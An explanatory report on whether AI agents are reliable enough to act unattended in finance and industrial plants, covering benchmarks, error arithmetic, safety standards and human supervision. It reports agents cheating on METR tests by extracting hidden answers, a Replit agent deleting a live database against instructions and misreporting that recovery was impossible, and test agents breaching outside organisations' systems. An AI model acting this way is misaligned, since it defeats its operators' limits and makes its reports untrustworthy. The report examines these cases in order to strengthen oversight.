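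In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents from three developers started 15 companies. All 15 lost money, between $18 and $503 each, and they made 12 sales in total. The five companies run by OpenAI's model had the smallest average loss, $89, but made no sales. Anthropic's made 11 sales and lost $203 on average, so agents can rank higher partly by doing very little. The test lasted 77 hours, according to a machine-written summary on SnipVote (*Make Me a Million-Bench*, 2026). Few human founders would have made a profit in that time either.

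In CEO-Bench, a Princeton simulation, each AI agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that only three models ended with more money than they started with, and that a simple set of fixed rules with no AI beat nearly all the models. For some financial decisions, the strongest alternative to an AI agent may therefore be a conventional program rather than a person.

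These tests put agents in the role of shopkeeper or founder. A company treasurer's job is narrower and has clearer rules. It involves tasks such as matching receipts to invoices and keeping a minimum balance in each account, and agents may well do better at it. But the sums are larger, so inventing figures as a treasurer does more damage than giving away a discount in a shop.

### What finance stands to gain

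The speed of AI systems can be dangerous, but some financial decisions require it. A bank has about a second to accept or refuse a card payment, so employees can't check each one for fraud. Suppose 1,000 out of a million payments are fraudulent, and a machine-learning model catches 90% of them while wrongly blocking 1% of the honest ones. It would block 900 fraudulent payments and about 10,000 honest ones. Only about one in 12 blocked payments would be fraudulent, but the system may still be worth having, because an honest customer can confirm the purchase and try again.

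Automated dealers also improve liquidity, the ease with which people can trade without moving the price. A narrow gap between the best buying and selling prices makes trading cheap, and in CME's account of 6 May 2010, that gap stayed at a quarter of a point in the E-mini for most of the hour, even during a severe fall. But the machines withdrew when sellers most needed them, and the gap reached 6.5 points for a fraction of a millisecond.

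Financial authorities see both benefits and dangers in AI. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee accepted that AI could make markets more efficient, but warned that firms might take similar positions and sell together under stress. It also said a trading model could learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. The International Monetary Fund had argued in October 2024 that exchanges should review whether their trading halts suit faster, AI-driven markets. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across countries, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI, and it singled out dependence on a few suppliers as a concern. These warnings are about what could happen, and none of the three bodies reported that a language-model agent had already caused a market crisis.

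### Payments that nobody can take back

A wrong payment costs less if the company can recover it:

expected loss = number of payments × error rate × average amount × share not recovered

If a company's agent makes 10,000 payments a month of £4,000 each and gets one in a thousand wrong, it misdirects ten payments, worth £40,000 in total. The company loses £2,000 if it recovers 95% of that money and £36,000 if it recovers 10%, even though the agent is equally accurate in both cases.

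Card payments are among the easiest to reverse, because the card network has a procedure for disputing a charge and returning the money. An instant bank transfer usually becomes final within seconds, and recovering it depends on the money still being in the account and the receiving bank agreeing to return it. There is generally no bank that can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer. Fraudsters prefer the faster and more final methods, so a payment that an agent mistakenly makes to a dishonest stranger is harder to recover than one it sends twice to a regular supplier.

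A company can make its payments more reversible by having its bank hold any transfer to a new account for 24 hours. Staff can cancel the transfer during that time, though the delay will annoy some suppliers. Urgent payments to known accounts can go through immediately.

It also needs a limit on the total, just as Knight needed one. If a bank only refuses single payments over £5,000, an agent could send 200 payments of £4,900 in an afternoon, or £980,000 in total. A daily cap of £50,000 would stop the agent after ten payments.

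## Are current models reliable enough to act unattended?

A daily cap on payments limits the cost of an agent's mistakes but doesn't make them less frequent. An unattended agent may take hundreds of actions between human checks, so even a low error rate per action can be a problem.

### How small errors add up

If each action succeeds with probability p, and a failure on one action doesn't change the odds on the next, then:

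chance that n actions all succeed = pⁿ

| Success per action | Chance that 200 actions all succeed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 98% |

An agent must average no more than about one error per 1,900 actions to have a 90% chance of completing 200 actions without an error.

The formula overstates the risk when an agent can notice and correct its mistakes. A coding agent that mistypes a command usually gets an error message and tries again. If an agent with a 99% success rate per action repairs 90% of its errors, it leaves one uncorrected error per 1,000 actions, and the 13% in the table rises to 82%. Much of the recent progress seems to have come from better error correction. Kwa and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attribute models' growing ability to finish long tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

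An agent can correct a mistake, though, only if it finds out while the mistake can still be undone. A bank confirms a transfer to a fraudster the same way it confirms one to a supplier, so the agent may see no sign of a problem until the money is gone.

Trying again also helps less when the errors share a cause. The National Academies describe a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night. The car's software classified her as a vehicle, then a bicycle, then an unknown object, and kept switching between them, which delayed the braking. It had several chances to classify her correctly, but the same scene confused it each time.

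### How long a task can an agent finish?

The most widely cited measure of what agents can do alone is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It does not measure how long the agent can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

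1. METR pays experts to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

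The table combines figures from METR's January 2026 update, METR's time-horizon page and Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). In March, METR fixed an error, and the fix lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%, so the first two rows may be slightly high.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
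| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Time horizons are much shorter at 80% success. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a horizon of about four hours for Mythos Preview, read from METR's chart.

Even an 80% success rate would be far too low for most unattended work in a plant or a treasury department. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The two figures for Mythos Preview allow a rough guess. A curve of the kind METR uses that passes through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at four hours follows this rule:

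chance of success ÷ chance of failure = 16 hours ÷ task length

Extending the curve gives a task length of about ten minutes at 99% success and about one minute at 99.9%. Nobody has checked that the curve holds that far from the data, so these numbers show only how quickly the length of task a model can complete shrinks as the required reliability rises.

### Why METR distrusts its longest estimates

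METR can measure a model's limits only with tasks that the model sometimes fails, and it is running out of them. In a March post, METR (2026) notes that its roughly 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and that none is longer than 30 hours. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Lee reports that staff have called the Opus 4.6 result "extremely noisy".

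*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, suggests that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. Allowing for uncertainty in the time humans take to complete the tasks changed the rate at which horizons double by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if those times contain a systematic error.

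Cheating makes the newest models even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon depends heavily on whether such runs count as successes, and METR does not treat the result as a robust measurement. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described models' capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

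### Does real work look like the test?

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which suits a benchmark but leaves out much of what makes jobs hard. Records from inside AI companies show lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks without help:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
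|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success roughly doubled in seven months, but agents still failed more than half of the shorter tasks. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. An operator who knew only the average would underestimate agents at monitoring training runs and overestimate them at writing serving code.

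Naam estimates from such data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Even after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, it is a fifteenth of the four hours that METR's chart gives for Mythos Preview.

Part of that gap comes from how the two sides measure time. METR's experts are new to each task, and Naam cites estimates that someone who knows the work could be up to ten times faster, so a task that takes a newcomer four hours might take an experienced employee 24 minutes. But the companies were using newer models than Mythos Preview, and the benchmark trend predicts longer horizons for those models. On that basis, Naam estimates the gap at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

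### Does an agent succeed every time?

A 50% success rate could mean that an agent always completes half of the tasks, or that it completes each task half of the time. The difference matters because an operator could safely hand over the tasks that the agent always completes. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

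Succeeding "every time" in six attempts is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent fails a task with probability f, the chance that it succeeds six times in a row is (1 − f)⁶, which falls to 5% when f is about 39%. Six successes therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 39%. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded ten times out of ten on most of the simulated plant faults, but even that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% at the same confidence level.

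More capable models are not necessarily much more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured, among other things, whether agents give the same result on repeated runs and cope with small changes to a task. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

These success rates don't measure how bad the failures are. An agent that submits an unfinished spreadsheet and one that wipes the company's accounts would both fail the task. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work, one of which is that very few of the tasks punish mistakes. An agent with an 80% horizon of four hours could therefore cause a disaster once a month or go a century without one.

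### The failure rates that safety standards demand

Industrial engineers set limits on how often equipment may fail dangerously. The main international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, divides safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). One example of a safety function is closing a valve before a tank overflows. For functions that run continuously or act more than once a year, the standard limits the average number of dangerous failures per hour.

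The 3/n rule applied to the trucks' accident record also shows how much testing each limit would require. A machine would have to run for about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure to show, with 95% confidence, that such failures occur less than once per 100,000 hours.

| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
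| SIL 2 | 1 per million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 per 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years |

For functions that act at most once a year, the standard instead requires the chance of failure when needed to be below one in ten at SIL 1 and below one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

These limits apply to safety functions, so an AI system that runs a kiln does not have to meet them if separate equipment shuts the kiln down in an emergency. The first row is also a useful benchmark for ordinary controllers, because under IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, engineers cannot assume that a controller fails dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours unless they built it as a safety system.

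An agent that issues one command a minute issues six million in 100,000 hours. To stay within the limit of one dangerous command in that time, it can make no more than one error in 6,000 commands if one in a thousand errors is dangerous, and only one in six million if every error is dangerous. By comparison, the National Academies cite an image-recognition error rate of just under 3% as one of deep learning's great successes.

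Even the best record of a learned controller falls short of this kind of proof. The ENEOS controller's four years without a problem come to about 35,000 hours, less than an eighth of the time needed to demonstrate SIL 1. Its record alone can't show that it is as safe as the standard requires, though it may be.

A fleet of a thousand identical machines would reach 300,000 hours in less than two weeks, but might never operate through a frost, a maintenance shutdown or a change to a new supplier's raw material. The calculation also assumes that the machines do not change. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, a company needs 137 machines running around the clock to collect 300,000 hours before it has to start again. It could count some of the old hours if it could show that the update did not affect the task, which is easier to show for a controller with two valves than for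 a general-purpose language model.

IEC 61508 avoids part of this problem by not relying on operating hours alone. It also prescribes how engineers specify, write and check the code, because a software fault is a design mistake that exists in every copy. Engineers have much less to check in a language model, because nobody writes its behaviour line by line.

### When coding agents damaged live systems

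Programmers were among the first to let language-model agents act on working systems, and some of those agents caused damage. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that sells coding tools. By his account, he had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. It still deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he was able to recover it.

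Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones and promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Separating the databases limits the agent from outside, whereas Lemkin's ban on changes was only an instruction.

A later case at Amazon shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as an AI failure. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had deleted and rebuilt part of a live system in December 2025, interrupting a cloud service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, arguing that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that any other tool or a manual command could have done the same damage. It also said the incident affected only a cost-tracking service in one of its two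 regions in mainland China.

Both accounts can be true, since the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose to delete. Amazon's defence is not very reassuring for a company deciding whether to leave an agent unattended, because wrong permissions are a common mistake. However, neither case gives a failure rate, because developers have used such agents for an enormous number of tasks and the news did not cover the ones that went well.

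### Agents that exceeded their authority

The deletions look like mistakes. A different problem arises when an agent pursues its assigned goal by means its operators have prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in METR's tests, although METR cautions that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. If the scorer misses the cheating, a model that cheats more gets a higher success rate.

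Agents have also crossed such lines outside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation the following month found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that it had set up wrongly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* links these incidents to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown in AI development.

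The developers had asked these agents to attack something, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an invoice agent would break into a supplier's computer. They are stronger evidence about containment, because two of the most experienced AI companies failed to keep agents within the limits the companies had set.

OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By late November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, rising faster after the Hugging Face incident.

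### People fail too

Defenders of automation reply that human workers are unreliable as well, and they have good evidence. Process plants have long estimated how often their staff make mistakes. One widely used method is HEART, which the British engineer Jeremy Williams published in 1986. It gives typical error rates for different kinds of task:

| Task | Typical error rate |
|---|---|
| Complex task that needs a high level of understanding and skill | 16% |
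| Rapid, well-practised routine task | 2% |
| Changing a system's state by following a procedure, with some checking | 0.3% |
| Completely familiar, well-designed task with time to correct errors | 0.04% |

Analysts then multiply the rate to account for bad conditions, by up to 11 if the worker is short of time. The figures are approximate and rest partly on expert judgement.

A person with an error rate of 0.3% per action would complete 200 actions without a mistake only 55% of the time. At an error rate of 2%, the chance falls below 2%. Plants still run for years without a disaster, because workers notice most of their slips, colleagues catch others and safety equipment deals with some of the rest. No plant expects an operator to meet the limits in IEC 61508 unaided, so it would be unfair to reject an AI system merely because it can't either. A fair test would compare people with the AI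 when each has its own checks and safety equipment.

Benchmarks can also overstate human performance. METR calculates its human times only from successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed ones would raise the models' time horizons by 28–47%.

A comparison between AI agents and human workers has to account for the cost of errors as well as their number, because some errors cost far more than others. Suppose a clerk gets one payment in 100 wrong, at an average cost of £100. An agent gets only one in 1,000 wrong, but one in 100 of its errors costs £1 million and the rest cost £100 each. The clerk's errors then cost an average of £1 per payment, and the agent's cost about £10. A trial of 10,000 payments would probably miss this, because the agent would make only about ten errors, with a roughly 90% chance that none of them cost £1 million.

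The people and the AI also have to do the same work. If the agent handles the routine invoices and passes the confusing ones to a clerk, the clerk's error rate will look worse because the clerk's cases are harder. A company can avoid this by giving both every case for several months but carrying out only the human's decisions, much as operators at ENEOS reviewed the controller's recommendations before it took over the valves. There may be no emergency in those months, so to compare how they handle one, the company would have to put the staff and the AI through the same simulated emergencies, including some that neither had practised.

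## Can human supervisors catch the errors in time?

If an AI agent is not reliable enough to work alone, a company can pay a person to watch it and step in when it makes an error. This helps only if that person notices the error, understands it and can still prevent the damage. Research on automation, much of it older than language models, gives reasons to doubt all three.

### Bainbridge's argument

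Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied how people work with automated process plants. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation leaves people with the hardest moments of a job and takes away the practice that prepared them. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, which often includes emergencies.
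2. Skills fade when people don't use them. A practised operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of watching, the practised operator may control the plant like a beginner.
3. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves mainly by adjusting it and seeing what happens.
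4. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual just when they have less.

Human supervisors also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant when they step in. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Somebody who responds to an alarm has to act before they have had time to learn this.

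Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor automated systems reliably. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to judge those decisions.

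The problem is worst where automation works best, because operators at a smoothly running plant get much less practice than those who deal with alarms all day. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants depended on skills people had gained by running them by hand, which later generations would not have. At ENEOS, operators once adjusted the distillation column's two valves by hand, but a recent recruit may never have needed to.

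### Watching a machine that usually works

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how steady automation affects attention. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the system missed. The system's reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

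After about 20 minutes, the people with constant automation were substantially worse at catching its failures. In separate trials, participants who only had to monitor the system caught failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. Competing work therefore seems to cause much of the trouble, by drawing attention away from a machine that appears to be working. But the sessions were short, and a control room may go months without a serious failure, so dedicated monitors may not perform as well over a night shift.

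*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 research review, concludes that experts become complacent as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. People also miss problems that an automated aid fails to point out, and follow the aid when its advice is wrong. According to the review, neither training nor instructions prevent these mistakes. The driver who passed within 10 metres of a driverless truck, possibly because he trusted it to stop, may have made one of these mistakes.

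### Approving an agent's actions

An agent can ask for approval hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. That weakens the expected safety advantage of approval over monitoring, which is that nothing happens until a person consents.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to take an action. That does not prove they are careless, since most of the requests are probably safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of whether people catch dangerous requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran,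 and recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. An automated check, which uses an AI model to classify each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic sells the product and wanted to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers also had little to lose, because they were working on somebody else's code in a test environment. A plant operator who could be hurt by a mistake might check more carefully. Still, the detection rate would have to rise well above 13.6% before manual approval became a strong safeguard.

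The results also suggest that people may not catch much of what an automated check misses. The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, or 5%. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Adding human approval would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in a mode that skips permission checks, so a company that requires approval may not be getting it.

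### Fourteen seconds per action

An illustrative example shows how quickly the work adds up. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions in an eight-hour shift and one supervisor has to approve each of them. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, which leaves about 14 seconds per action with no breaks. The number of errors that get through is:

errors missed = actions × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

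If 0.5% of the actions are wrong, there are ten errors in a shift. A supervisor who catches 70% of them misses three.

Anthropic's testers caught far less than 70%. At their average of 13.6%, the supervisor would miss between eight and nine of the ten errors. At the 5% they managed after 50 requests, the supervisor would miss nine or ten. At this pace, the supervisor would reach the 50th request after only 12 minutes. The testers' commands were not typical errors, so these figures only show how much the result depends on the supervisor's attention.

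In fourteen seconds, a supervisor can compare an invoice with an order if both are on the screen, but cannot phone the supplier, inspect a pump or work out why an agent wants to change a reactor's feed. A rushed supervisor may rely on the agent's explanation, which can sound sensible even when the action is wrong. In Xia's tests on a production line, a language model gave a plausible reason for reversing a conveyor when it should have called for help.

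### Can working with AI weaken a person's skills?

A supervisor also needs to be able to do the job when the AI is off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others.

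The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
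| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

Doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) after the tool arrived. When they used the tool, their rate was still somewhat lower than before, though that difference could be due to chance. A hospital that compared only aided and unaided detection after the tool arrived would have concluded that AI improved detection, and would have missed the drop in unaided performance.

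The study does not show that AI caused the drop. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and the patients differed between the two periods. The centres also carried out more examinations in the second period (1,382, up from 795) because the suspension of Poland's screening programme left room for more patients from the waiting list. Doctors may have missed more growths if they hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

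Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urged caution in comments published in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). An editorial about a different study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that study's results reassuring. Whether using AI erodes skills is therefore still an open question, even for colonoscopy.

Three months seems a short time for doctors averaging almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused and felt less responsible when the AI was off. If so, the same effect could appear in a plant well before its operators forget how to run it. CISA and its partner agencies warn industrial operators that staff who rely too much on AI may overlook safety information that the AI misses, and may lose the ability to run equipment by hand.

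### What makes supervision work better?

A company can have its supervisor review only the actions that could do serious harm or are irreversible. Suppose that 100 of the agent's 2,000 actions meet this standard and that errors are spread evenly, so these actions include half an error per shift on average. With almost five minutes for each action, the supervisor might catch 95% of these errors instead of 70%, though both rates are assumptions.

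| What the supervisor reviews | Time per action | Serious errors missed | Minor errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 actions | 14 seconds | One every 7 shifts | About 3 per shift |
| The 100 serious actions | 4.8 minutes | One every 40 shifts | Between 9 and 10 per shift |

The company accepts more minor errors in exchange for fewer serious ones. People may give larger decisions more thought, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests. They may reject many plans as a matter of taste, though, so these rates don't measure how well they catch errors. Some engineers already review selectively. One in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the agent act on his own code without prompts but reviews work that affects other teams. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

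The rule for identifying serious actions has to be separate from the agent, because an agent that misunderstands a payment may also misjudge how much it matters. A bank, for instance, can flag every payment to a new account. The rule also has to cover totals, as a daily payment cap does.

**Supervisors should have independent instruments.** The evidence for this comes mostly from accidents. At Buncefield, staff watched a gauge that had stuck, and watching it more closely would not have shown them that the tank was still filling. A supervisor who sees only an agent's summary of its work is in a similar position. Replit's coding agent reported that a user's deleted data could not be restored, and he learned that this was wrong by trying to restore it. Bainbridge endorsed a proposal to wire the displays for a plant's main readings directly to the equipment, so that they would still work if the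 computer failed.

A controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as when it opens a cooling valve further to make up for deposits in a reactor. An operator who sees only the temperature gets no warning, but the valve position would show the problem developing. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to report unusual adjustments and to fail obviously.

Adding alarms does not always help supervisors catch errors. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further mistakes.

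Bainbridge suggested that operators keep up their manual skills by taking direct control for a short period in every shift or, where that is impractical, by training on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, precise reactions. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so for extreme situations she recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses.

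Practice can also improve attention. In laboratory experiments, people monitored automation better when experimenters periodically handed the task back to them. This is consistent with the 2010 review's finding that simple practice does not cure complacency, because taking back the task changes what people do during the shift. A short spell of manual control may reduce output, but it also lets the company check whether its staff can still run the plant.

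In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, participants who had only one job monitored well, which suggests that employers should have enough supervisors to give each one few competing duties. The half-hour limit on attention is a reason to have enough supervisors to rotate, yet some controllers of driverless trucks have worked six hours without a break.

**Leave time to intervene.** A supervisor needs time to notice a problem, understand it and act. Bainbridge's advice depends on how fast the process can fail:

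- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically.
- If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong and shut it down by hand.
- If it can fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot make it so, and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

On this advice, a person could supervise an agent that changes a kiln's set point once an hour, but not a trading program that can lose millions of dollars in a minute. A company can sometimes give supervisors enough time by delaying an action, as with the 24-hour hold on payments to new accounts.

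### What does supervision cost?

Good supervision uses up some of the labour that automation was meant to save. If a careful check takes two minutes, checking all 2,000 of the agent's actions takes 67 hours, more than eight people can do in a shift. If the agent replaced six clerks, the company would need more staff than before. Checking only the 100 serious actions takes three hours and 20 minutes, which leaves one supervisor time for breaks and practice.

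The cost of supervision matters much less where one person oversees a lot of expensive equipment. In the copper-mine example, the driverless trucks save $45 million a year. Staffing one extra control-room post would take 4.5 people and, at an assumed $200,000 each, cost $900,000 a year, or 2% of the saving. The mine could afford several such posts, whereas one more careful reviewer could wipe out the whole saving at the company with the invoice agent.

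Having people check a computer's decisions can even make the results worse. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

A company can save money by naming a supervisor without giving that person the time, information or authority to catch errors. Bainbridge called watching automation one of the worst kinds of job, because it is very boring but carries great responsibility. When an error gets through, the records show that the supervisor approved it, even if the supervisor had only 14 seconds to decide.

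The 2018 crash of a self-driving Uber car in Arizona shows that blame can fall on the human supervisor. Uber had one safety driver in the car, after earlier using two people per vehicle. US accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also faulted Uber for doing too little to prevent such inattention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

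A company can test whether its supervisors catch errors by adding harmless test errors to the queue and counting how many they catch. It should tell supervisors about the tests, since Bainbridge warned that people stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often. With 50 test errors, a measured detection rate of 70% would be accurate to within about 13 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a working safeguard from one with the 13.6% detection rate that Anthropic's testers achieved.

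## Can independent safety systems contain a faulty AI controller?

People miss many of an AI agent's errors, even when they approve each action. Process engineers instead assume that whatever controls the plant will sometimes be wrong, and install simpler equipment to prevent a disaster when it is. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) applies this approach to AI. Koelemij, who has worked in process automation for over 45 years, distinguishes AI safety, which tries to make the model trustworthy, from process safety, which has to keep the plant safe even when the model is wrong. He would let AI optimise a plant within limits, but not change the shutdown logic or the trip settings (the readings at which a shutdown starts).

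If he is right, a company has to prove that a device much simpler than a language model will stop the reactor in time, not that the model will never order a dangerous temperature.

### Layers of protection

The first edition of IEC 61511, the process-plant standard that the IEC (2003) has since revised, arranges a plant's defences in layers around the process:

1. **Control.** The main controller and the operators keep the process in its normal range.
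2. **Prevention.** Alarms prompt operators to correct a problem, the safety system shuts the process down, and mechanical devices such as relief valves work without any software.
3. **Mitigation.** Other equipment limits the harm if something escapes.
4. **Plant emergency response.** Staff evacuate.
5. **Community emergency response.** The authorities warn people nearby.

An AI controller belongs to the first layer. Once the safety system in the second layer has put the process into a safe state, it normally has to keep the process there until someone performs a reset. Staff also need a manual shutdown control, such as an emergency stop button, that bypasses the safety system's logic.

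### Why a worse controller still matters

Engineers call any event that requires the safety system to act a demand. For a plant where demands are rare:

accidents per year = demands per year × chance that the safety system fails on demand

The table applies this to an illustrative reactor. It shows the average time between accidents for two controllers and two shutdown systems.

| The controller causes a dangerous state | Shutdown fails once in 100 demands | Shutdown fails once in 1,000 demands |
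|---|---|---|
| Once every 10 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
| Once a year | 100 years | 1,000 years |

With the cheaper shutdown system, replacing a good controller with a bad one makes accidents ten times as frequent. If an accident costs $500 million, the expected loss rises from $0.5 million to $5 million a year. The plant could restore the original risk by buying a shutdown system that fails a tenth as often, which means moving up one safety integrity level.

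The formula no longer applies if demands are frequent. In the worst case, the AI pushes the reactor towards its limit all the time, so an accident follows as soon as the shutdown system fails. To keep accidents down to one in 1,000 years, the shutdown system must fail dangerously no more than once in 8.8 million hours. That is close to the limit for SIL 3, the second-strictest level, whereas SIL 1 was enough with the good controller. Safety systems can therefore contain even a completely untrusted controller, but they have to be much more reliable.

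A plant can also measure how bad its controller is by counting demands, the times its safety system has to shut the plant down, because accidents are too rare to count. By the 3/n rule, three years without a demand would rule out, with 95% confidence, an average of more than one a year. Ruling out more than one every ten years would take 30 years without a demand on one reactor, or one year on 30 similar reactors.

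### How far can a plant rely on its main controller?

IEC 61511 lets engineers assume, at best, one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for an ordinary controller. That is about one every 11 years, close to the rate for the good controller in the table. The *Functional Safety Podcast*, from the safety consultancy Kenexis, describes the sentence setting this limit as probably the most disputed in the standard, because a plant that claims a lower failure rate has in effect declared its controller to be SIL 1 safety equipment.

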